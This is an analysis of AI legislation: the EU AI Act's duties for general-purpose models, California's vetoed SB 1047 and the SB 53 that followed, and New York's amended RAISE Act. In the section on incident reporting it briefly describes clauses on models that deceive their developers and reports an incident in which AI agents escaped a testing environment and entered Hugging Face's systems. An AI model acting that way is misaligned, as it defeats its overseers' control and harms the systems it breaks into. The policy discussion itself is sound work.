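The three governments won a large role for codes of practice. Developers can meet their duties by following a code drawn up with industry, which was written later and contains much of the practical detail. Developers of ordinary models mainly have to write documentation, similar to the model cards the three governments proposed. Parliament's proposed duty for developers to reduce risks now applies only to the top tier of models.

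Developers also got more time. Once the duties began to apply, they faced no fines for the first year, and models already on the market at the start had two years to comply. France, whose president had lobbied for open-source developers such as Mistral, could welcome the exemption for open models.

Opponents of automatic penalties lost mainly on legal force. They had wanted penalties to depend on repeated breaches, a new study and a later decision. Under the Act, fines became available automatically after the first year, and the Commission can impose common rules if a code of practice is inadequate. The Act also kept the second tier, which requires providers to test and secure their models, reduce risks and report incidents. France then tried and failed to raise the threshold for that tier and to narrow the copyright disclosures.

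The three governments would probably have got some of what they wanted anyway, since Parliament had accepted lighter duties for ordinary models in October, before they objected. The removal of the audits fits the timing of their campaign better, because the audits were in Spain's draft of 5 November but not in the draft of 28 November.

### Two other late trades

The Commission's original proposal treated every AI system in certain sensitive areas, such as employment, as high-risk. Companies disliked this, and Uber complained that it ruled out case-by-case assessment. Parliament's June text let a company notify the authorities that its system posed no significant risk. During the trilogues, the Commission proposed a filter that let companies decide for themselves that their systems met the conditions for exemption. This became the exemption in Article 6.

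Parliament's legal service warned that the filter left "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether the strict rules applied to them. More than a hundred civil society groups also objected. The negotiators adjusted the filter and agreed on the mechanism on 24 October, six weeks before the marathon final talks. The filter is a serious weakening that Parliament itself helped to start. In 2026, lawmakers also delayed the high-risk duties.

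Negotiators found it harder to agree on police use of live facial recognition. The Commission had proposed a ban with exceptions, one of which covered suspects in 32 types of crime. The Council widened the exceptions, and Parliament voted to remove them all. In an October 2023 note, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue*, Spain suggested shortening the list to 16 crimes and adding safeguards such as prior approval by a judge.

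Parliament did not get its full ban. Police may use the technology to look for victims of abduction and trafficking, to prevent terrorism and to find people suspected of serious crimes, as Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports. These uses are limited in time and place. In return, the Council accepted other bans, including ones on indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build databases and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. Parliament had wanted the emotion recognition ban to cover police and border guards too.

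### The case made for Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The three governments' argument about competition centred on two young companies. Mistral, founded in Paris in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, announced $500 million in funding that November. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned part of it, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said Europe would gain little from the best regulation if it had no European companies.

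Their better argument was that risk comes from how a model is used. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's livelihood. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's chief executive, wanted to regulate such uses, not the underlying technology. The Act already had rules for high-risk uses, so further rules for the model might add paperwork but not much safety.

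Critics replied that some faults begin in the model. If a developer trains it on biased data or leaves a security hole, every product built on it can inherit the problem, and a hospital that buys one of those products can't easily inspect the model. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis argued that the non-paper would shift compliance and liability costs onto thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. Rules on use also work poorly against criminals who use general-purpose models to write malware, because they won't file risk assessments.

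The governments also argued that the rules would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Compliance has fixed costs, and Habeck feared that very large companies could bear them while a company like Aleph Alpha would struggle. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the American giants. This is a good reason to spare new entrants, but it is hard to reconcile with the non-paper, because tiers were the obvious way to spare them. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate from the think tank The Future Society that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

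The three governments may have opposed the rules because they expected their own companies to reach that tier before long. If so, they were asking for lighter rules for companies that would by then be as powerful as the ones people worried about. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that these companies would reach it and expected European firms to build applications on American models. If he was right, most European firms stood to gain from the documentation that model developers would have to give them.

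### The lobbying evidence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations. For members of Parliament, the figure was 185 of 277. These counts show who had access but not what the meetings changed, and the campaign group has an interest in suggesting that they changed a lot.

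The documents the group obtained from the Swedish government are more useful. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the same four-column format that the negotiators used, with its own suggestions in the column for the agreed text. Few civil society groups could afford to produce one. Microsoft wrote on 13 October that the Act should focus on "only the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported the tiers. The group calls this clear evidence of inside knowledge. That is plausible, because Spain had consulted all the governments on its proposals between 4 and 12 October and any of them could have leaked the proposals. But Microsoft could also have argued for this without a leak.

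Before the December deal, the group concluded in its report that the large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements that models needed. But the deal went against the companies on several points. Negotiators kept the top tier, which Google had asked them to reject. They also kept the copyright disclosures that Google and Microsoft wanted removed, though only at a general level of detail. Microsoft had also asked for the references to independent experts to be removed, and the Act does not require developers to use such experts. That result can't be credited to Microsoft alone, because the US government had also asked for weaker wording on independence.

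### Which demands held

Parliament's negotiators gave up a good deal on which models had which duties, but they kept the principle that duties for the most powerful models would be set in law. The most likely reason is that they made this a condition of the whole Act, which could not pass without Parliament. They stated the condition on 27 November, and members from different parties had already called the alternative unacceptable. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, described near-empty model rules as "an absolute no go", and the more business-friendly Axel Voss publicly rejected the non-paper.

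The documents show only the order of events: Parliament stated its condition, Spain circulated binding duties the next day, and the Act contains them. Spain had been consulting governments on its compromise texts since 9 November, so it may well have drafted those duties before Parliament stated its condition. The deadline also mattered, because Spain's presidency was about to end. No public minutes show what anyone offered during the marathon talks, so any account of a trade between coverage and binding duties is inference.

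Parliament also held out for a full ban on facial recognition and did not get it, which suggests that firmness alone is not enough. Spain's note of 24 November described member states' flexibility on the prohibitions as "very limited", whereas open resistance on general-purpose models came mainly from three governments. Making agreement conditional on a demand probably works best when the other side is divided. It also helps if the other side wants the law to pass, but police forces had little to lose from having no EU ban.

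Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said his side had worked out scenarios for each of the main disputes before 6 December. This is sensible preparation for any negotiator, and it should include deciding which duties to insist on even if the law fails as a result. On numbers, negotiators should open with a stricter figure than the one they want, because the other side will expect to meet in the middle. If Parliament had opened at 10^25 instead of a lower figure, splitting the difference in the same way would have produced a threshold of about 3 × 10^25, and fewer models would face the strict duties today.

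## Choosing between duties to prevent harm and duties to disclose

The EU's negotiators kept a binding duty on developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks. Eight months later, California's legislature passed a stricter version of that duty in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure duties.

### What the bill required in spring 2024

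The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the 20 March version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability that would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that ruled this out certified its finding under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

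All other developers had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. They could not train or release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. They had to arrange audits only "as appropriate". A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would issue standards, review developers' yearly certificates and advise the Attorney General, who could sue. The maximum fine was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation.

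After the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, an Assembly committee made it tougher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains that the word "refrain" arguably required developers only to try their best, so the committee replaced it with a flat ban on release. The committee also removed the exemption for models certified as safe, because developers would have had to certify a model before it existed. Starting in 2028, developers would also have needed an outside auditor's certificate before release. The final bill moved the start of audits up to 2026 but made them yearly and no longer a condition of release.

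The bill's coverage had narrowed by June. The benchmark clause was gone, and a newly trained model was covered only if the computing power used to train it had also cost more than $100 million.

### The August amendments one by one

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if she accepted a long list of changes. Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, the power to sue or penalise a company for unsafe practice before any harm occurs. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, publish them and tell the truth about them. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak plan had contributed to it.

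The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, but its main powers went to the existing Government Operations Agency, and the board overseeing this work grew from five members to nine. The bill let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold, although Anthropic had wanted it to be able only to raise it.

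Company officers would now sign a "statement of compliance" without the threat of a perjury charge. Existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still apply, and the Attorney General's remedies against the company were civil. Anthropic had also asked for this change, as had the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which warned that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving a dire but unlikely outcome off a list of risks.

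The earlier text required protocols to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The amended text required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A developer that tests thoroughly and still misses a new kind of danger may have failed to provide reasonable assurance, but it has probably taken reasonable care. Courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, as Anthropic's letter had suggested.

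Under the amended text, the Attorney General could fine a developer only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. He could still ask a court to stop other violations if they threatened irreparable injury. The spring text had put no such condition on fines, but had required harm or imminent danger for court orders. Anthropic got much of what it wanted from the change, but still thought the court orders could lead to overreach.

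Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on it would have no duties as a developer. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion, that threshold would have been $100 million.

This last amendment seems to have introduced a mistake. The drafters also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a "covered model derivative" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Read literally, the definition covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If someone had cheaply trained away a model's safeguards, the resulting copy would have fallen outside the definition, and the original developer's duties towards it would have been open to dispute.

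Other August changes made the bill stricter. The state's rules for auditors became binding, whereas the Division would previously have issued only guidance, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be fined. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with sensitive parts blacked out, instead of just sending them to the state. Anthropic had also called for published protocols in its letter, so a company's lobbying added a disclosure duty. It had not asked for the binding auditor rules, which it later listed among its worries.

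Anthropic did not get several other changes it wanted. The bill still required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 15 days Anthropic preferred, and its whistleblower protection stayed broader than Anthropic wanted. In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and said its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

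The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day. Wiener's office gave the votes as 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The Assembly majority was five votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Newsom's argument, step by step

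In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

He argued that size is a poor guide to risk. Smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as large ones, and a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The premise is sound, and the Assembly privacy committee had written in June that a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute might one day be capable of critical harm. Under the bill, the state could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the legislature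 acted.

Newsom's criticism that the bill left out small models is an argument for covering more models. The veto left small and large models as unregulated as before. Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would have made the public complacent. The drafters had also made the bill more open to his criticism by dropping the benchmark clause, which would have covered some efficient models. The cost floor that Wiener had pointed to when startups complained now supported an argument for a veto.

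Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model. He said it didn't consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This is a good point about harms such as biased hiring, and the European companies that wanted to regulate uses rather than models had made it too. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 covered, because a chatbot that normally helps with homework can also give instructions for attacking a power grid, if it is capable of producing them and its safeguards fail. The bill also didn't impose separate requirements on each function. A developer would test the model before release, however customers later used it.

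Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law based on actual danger would cover risky small models and exempt harmless large ones. But applying such a law requires finding out which models are dangerous, and testing them was one of the bill's main requirements.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, supported him on this, writing that the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Anthropic also described safety practice as original research. The bill made some allowance for this through yearly reviews of protocols and thresholds, and it required developers to consider federal guidance.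 But a company could still have been sued over its level of care before anyone had settled what good care was.

### Does the stated reason explain the veto?

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047. It also does not take into account the setting in which people use a model, and it applies its fullest duties only to large companies. SB 53 leaves a small company with a dangerous specialised model at least as free as SB 1047 would have. If Newsom had considered size an unacceptable basis for regulation, he should have vetoed both bills.

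He may have thought that a crude threshold is tolerable when the duties attached to it are light. Making a harmless model's developer publish a safety plan wastes some staff time, but forbidding or delaying the model's release could cause a much larger loss. His complaint about "stringent standards" fits this reading, in which the size argument mattered mainly because the duties were heavy.

The demand for evidence fits his later conduct somewhat better, because SB 53 carried out recommendations from the experts he appointed, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. But the law left out the outside assessment they had favoured. Lobbying or worries about the state's economy may also have influenced him. He began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention competition with China, although several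 people urging him to veto the bill did.

### What other opponents said

Opponents had reasons that Newsom did not adopt, and some were better than his. The hardest to answer concerned open models, which a developer cannot recall or monitor once it has published them. The Assembly committee had tried to calm fears of a compulsory "kill switch" by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. The release ban was harder to soften because, to prevent misuse, it had to count the risk from what other people might do to the model, and that risk is much harder to manage when the model is open.

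Lofgren and Eshoo expected the bill to push developers towards closed models. They added that a model published in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway. Amendments could exempt small-scale tinkerers, but free release would still have conflicted with a duty to prevent misuse.

Another dispute was about who should be liable. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it should be the user who intends harm, not a developer who could not foresee it. Anthropic answered that courts rightly don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the maker can't prevent it, but that a developer can train an AI system to refuse. That is a fair reason for some duty of care, though not for holding a developer responsible for everything. The August text limited the bill to harms that a model had caused or "materially enabled".

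Andreessen Horowitz was right that some startups had raised well over $100 million and might train a covered model. It also cited three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill's reach was spreading. But that figure was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model already covered. The three models had passed it in their original training, which did not make them subject to the bill.

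In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress should make the rules because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, federal agencies have the expertise, and a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's position, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted".

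### Why the concessions did not bring a signature

The August amendments dealt with the complaints of companies and committees. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill's size threshold and its neglect of context, both of which the amendments had left largely unchanged. He mentioned none of the things Wiener had given up, including the Division, the perjury clause and the wording on reasonable assurance. Anthropic became less critical after the amendments, but it did not clearly endorse the bill and had no vote or veto.

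On 15 August, the day the committee amended the bill, eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress wrote about their objections to Newsom, who could veto it. According to OpenAI's letter, they encouraged him to do so if the Assembly passed the bill as it stood. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo praised several of the amendments but still opposed the bill.

After the veto, Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". This suggests that Newsom's office had not told him what it would accept. A governor has reasons to keep quiet, because stating his terms makes a later veto awkward. The concessions may have helped earlier by getting the bill out of the appropriations committee. But a sponsor who makes a concession to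 a company gets, at best, that company's support. The governor's administration helped negotiate the final amendments to SB 53, and he signed it.

Anthropic explained the depth of the opposition differently, saying the bill's supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". By August, critics had spent months attacking the perjury clause and the new agency, and people still remembered those attacks after the provisions were deleted. A drafter can avoid some of this opposition by never including provisions that add little safety, such as the duty to publish uniform prices for AI services, which Wiener also removed in August.

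### What came back in SB 53

| Duty or power | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, for large developers |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers in safety work | Employees in safety roles |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
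| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Damages for harm | Attorney General may seek them | No such clause |
| Dedicated state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Fines before any harm | Only for an imminent threat | Yes, for large developers that break the act |

SB 53 kept milder versions of SB 1047's disclosure duties and dropped its main prevention duties, but it allowed fines earlier. Under the amended SB 1047, a developer that ignored its own protocol would have faced no fine until there was harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine for the breach itself. Legislators apparently accepted penalties before harm once the violation was easy to define, such as failing to publish a plan or lying about it.

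SB 53 resembles the bill Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The company had asked for published plans whose content it could choose, enforcement mostly limited to honesty and to carrying out the plan, 15 days to report incidents, protection for employees only, and no new agency. SB 53 omits shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". Injured people can still sue under California's general negligence law, but without the help SB 1047 would have given in defining reasonable care.

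New York's legislators also lost their release ban but gained a state office for AI. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney has tried to revive the idea of a specialised state body with SB 813, which would create an AI standards commission. The Senate sent the bill to the Assembly by 31 votes to 7, according to his office's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The bill's title, the Voluntary AI Standards Act, shows how far the idea has moved from the Frontier Model Division.

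### A cheap duty or a first step?

Disclosure duties may survive because they change little about what companies do. Sixteen companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring the same thing mainly affected those that had fallen behind. Even Lofgren and Eshoo, who wanted SB 1047 defeated, praised its public reporting and whistleblower protections. Anthropic wrote that transparency had "very few downsides", but also that on its own it would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval.

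Disclosures can also become too long to be useful. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk for their own protection. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. The firm was criticizing SB 1047's certificates, but the same could happen to published safety frameworks.

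Predictability probably also affects which duties survive, and it may matter as much as cost. A developer whose models are safe would lose nothing directly from a ban on releasing unsafe ones. But after it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, the Attorney General or a court might disagree with it about which risks are "unreasonable". With a disclosure duty, it can check for itself whether it has published a plan. A prevention duty with a clearer test might therefore do better than SB 1047's did.

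The more hopeful argument is that disclosure makes later prevention rules possible. Under SB 1047, for example, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its protocol was better or worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. Nobody can make that comparison while the protocols are secret. Once they are public, their common practices can become a standard, and a company that falls well below it will find its conduct harder to defend, perhaps even under ordinary negligence law. Anthropic expected that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, after companies had learned what works.

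The record so far fits the first explanation better. California and New York both ended up with disclosure duties and no release ban. The hopeful argument would gain support if a legislature used published frameworks or incident reports to write a prevention duty that became law. Disclosure could also delay such a duty, because lawmakers can say they have already dealt with the problem. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies at least as well to the law he signed as to the bill he vetoed.

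Drafters who expect to lose a prevention duty can still choose disclosures that would help legislators write such a duty later. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" testing. The test results would be much more useful to a later legislature, because they would show where a release ban could set its limit and which existing models would exceed it.

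## Setting who is covered, what a breach costs and how fast to report

Like SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act once required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The legislature passed that version on 12 June 2025, but by March 2026 the requirement and the ban on releasing unsafe models were both gone. Anyone comparing the texts would notice those deletions. Governor Kathy Hochul also changed dollar amounts and definitions, and these edits are easier to get through because the usual description of the law stays true. "Large developers must report safety incidents or pay a fine" fits every version of the act, but the versions differ on who is large, what counts as an incident and how much the fine is.

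### Three versions of one act

Hochul returned the bill with her proposed changes, or redline, on 9 December 2025, 180 days after the vote and about ten days before her deadline. She crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with wording taken almost entirely from California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) both drew on copies of the redline. Legislative leaders then agreed to a revised version of her text, and she signed the original bill on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

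The table shows what changed between the bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Passed, June 2025 | Governor's redline, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
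| Releasing unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | As in California, mainly death or injury | As in California, mainly death or injury |
| Highest fine, first breach | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, later breaches | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
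| Court orders against a developer | Yes | Not reported | None in the act |
| New oversight office | No | None reported | Yes, paid for by large developers |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

In her signing memo, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes her calling the changes "certain clarifications", but they repealed and replaced the entire article. Her complaint about specificity is fair for the release ban, because the bill never said what made a risk "unreasonable". It does not explain the new coverage test or the lower fines, since $10 million and $1 million are equally specific.

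Ninety days after the signing was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments. The original text, including the release ban, therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

Summaries written between the two signings need checking against the texts. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert lists a yearly independent audit that is not in the passed bill, and it combines the old coverage test with the new fines.

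### Who drops out when revenue replaces computing cost

The passed bill and the final law define a frontier model using the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, but they define a large developer differently. The bill's definition was based on how much a company had spent on computing, while the law's is based on how much the company and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a lab has raised $3 billion from investors, spent $400 million on training and sold nothing. Under the June bill, it would have had to meet every duty in the act. Under the final law, it must report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and, when it releases a model, publish a short report with details such as the release date and intended uses, but it does not need a safety framework. As in California, the attorney general cannot fine it under the act.

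A fast-growing company gets a delay. If it earns $300 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, its full duties begin in January 2029. City & State pointed out that Chinese developers with low revenue may also avoid the full duties. A lab owned by a large group such as Alibaba would not, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

The bill also covered knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model using a larger one so that it gains similar abilities. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...*, reported that the sponsors had companies like China's DeepSeek in mind, and quoted a source who said of the redline, "They just let China off the hook."

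That overstates the loss, because a company still counted as a large developer under the bill only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled a single model for $6 million would have had no duties, and it would have had to distill seventeen of them to pass the $100 million threshold.

The new test also covers some developers that the bill would have left out. Apart from distilled models, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so models above 10^26 operations would have begun to fall outside it as chips became cheaper. The law has no minimum cost. It also gives some duties to smaller frontier developers, which had none under the bill.

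DLA Piper (2025) thought it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the two states' laws, even before New York adopted California's test. If few or none would have, the change may have exempted few existing companies, and it matters mostly for later entrants. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright evidently think the law leaves a gap. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), they introduced a bill in late October 2026 to cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

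Changing one word in a definition can change which developers a law covers. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a federal bill from July 2026 would define a large developer as one with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months. A lab with no sales would fall outside that definition however much it spent, but replacing "and" with "or" would include it once its spending reached $1 billion.

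### What a million dollars is worth

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first breach is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is like a $100 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year. Under the June bill, the maximum would have been $10 million, or 2% of revenue, for a first breach and $30 million, or 6%, for later ones.

The percentages are much smaller for a large lab. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $1 million fine is roughly 0.0015% of annual revenue, or about eight minutes' worth. The $3 million fine for a repeat breach equals 23 minutes of revenue, and even the $30 million that Hochul negotiated away would have equaled only about four hours. Cutting the fines therefore made the most difference to the smallest of the large developers.

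A fixed maximum fine also weakens as a company grows, even if nobody amends it. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the $1 million maximum shrank about twelvefold in a year relative to the company's revenue. The EU AI Act's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover grow with the company, and the maximum would be about $2 billion for a company earning $68 billion a year. Drafters who fear a late cut have another reason to prefer a percentage, because changing 3% to 0.0015% would look absurd, while changing $10 million to $1 million looks like a compromise.

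The law sets its maximum penalty per violation, so the penalties for several breaches can add up. It does not specify whether a report thirty days late counts as one violation or thirty. A developer may also worry more about bad publicity than about the money.

Dropping court orders from the act may matter more than cutting the fines, although it attracted less attention. A company that can pay the fine out of a few minutes' revenue has much more to fear from an order to withdraw its model. The June bill would have let the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to stop breaking the act. The final penalty clause provides only for fines, though the 2026 bill would let the attorney general seek such orders. The attorney general may still be able to get some orders without it, because New York law gives the office a general power to seek them against businesses that repeatedly break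 the law, and the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies alone.

### Seventy-two hours from what?

The sponsors' best-known success was restoring the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe strong efforts to extend the deadline to as many as 15 days.

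The law, however, kept California's definition of an incident. Suppose a developer finds on Monday morning that someone has stolen a model's weights. Under the June bill, it would have had to tell the state by Thursday morning if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which it very likely would be. Under the law, the theft counts as an incident only once it has injured or killed someone. The 72-hour deadline doesn't start until then, so before any injury it is no stricter than a 15-day one. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes injury or death. The clause on models that deceive their developers requires no injury, but it does require a materially higher catastrophic risk.

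The definition can miss incidents like one in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to StateScoop. The June bill listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and this escape would probably have met its test of increased risk. Under the final wording, which was not yet in force, a loss of control that injures nobody doesn't count, so the developer would have had to report the escape only if it fitted the deception clause, which is arguable. The 2026 bill would restore much of the lost coverage by requiring companies to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours.

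A drafter with limited bargaining power should therefore prioritize the definition of what must be reported over the reporting deadline. The state can still use a late report of a stolen model on day 15, but it may never learn of a theft that the definition doesn't cover.

### California's law as ceiling and floor

Newsom signed SB 53 while New York's bill was still waiting for Hochul, and both sides in Albany cited the California law to support their arguments. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said the same day that it showed that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC argued that if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard".

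SB 53 was a convenient upper limit for the governor because another Democratic governor had signed it and the companies were already preparing to comply. She could adopt it without defending any new burden, while each stricter provision needed its own justification. Copying SB 53 also explains parts of the redline that lobbying alone does not. Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

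Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. In the week of the redline, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund's leaders had said that state laws like the RAISE Act would help China win the AI race. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the fund had scared Hochul, but nobody has produced evidence of what influenced her.

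The legislators treated SB 53 as a minimum because an exact copy was worth little to them. The large developers already had these duties in California, so New York would have gained mainly the power to punish breaches itself. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. The sponsors therefore had little to lose from a veto, which made their refusal to accept a copy believable. Hochul had more reason to want a law. She was presenting New York as a leader on AI, and after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, a veto could have looked like giving in to him. The talks were private, so this is inferred from each side's position, but it fits the result, in which Hochul made limited concessions.

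Most of the sponsors' gains are slightly stricter versions of California's rules, with 72 hours to report instead of 15 days and a $3 million penalty for repeat breaches. None of the gains restored the release ban or the computing-cost test, and SB 53 had no wording on either to build on. New York also left out California's whistleblower protections, which the June bill had lacked too.

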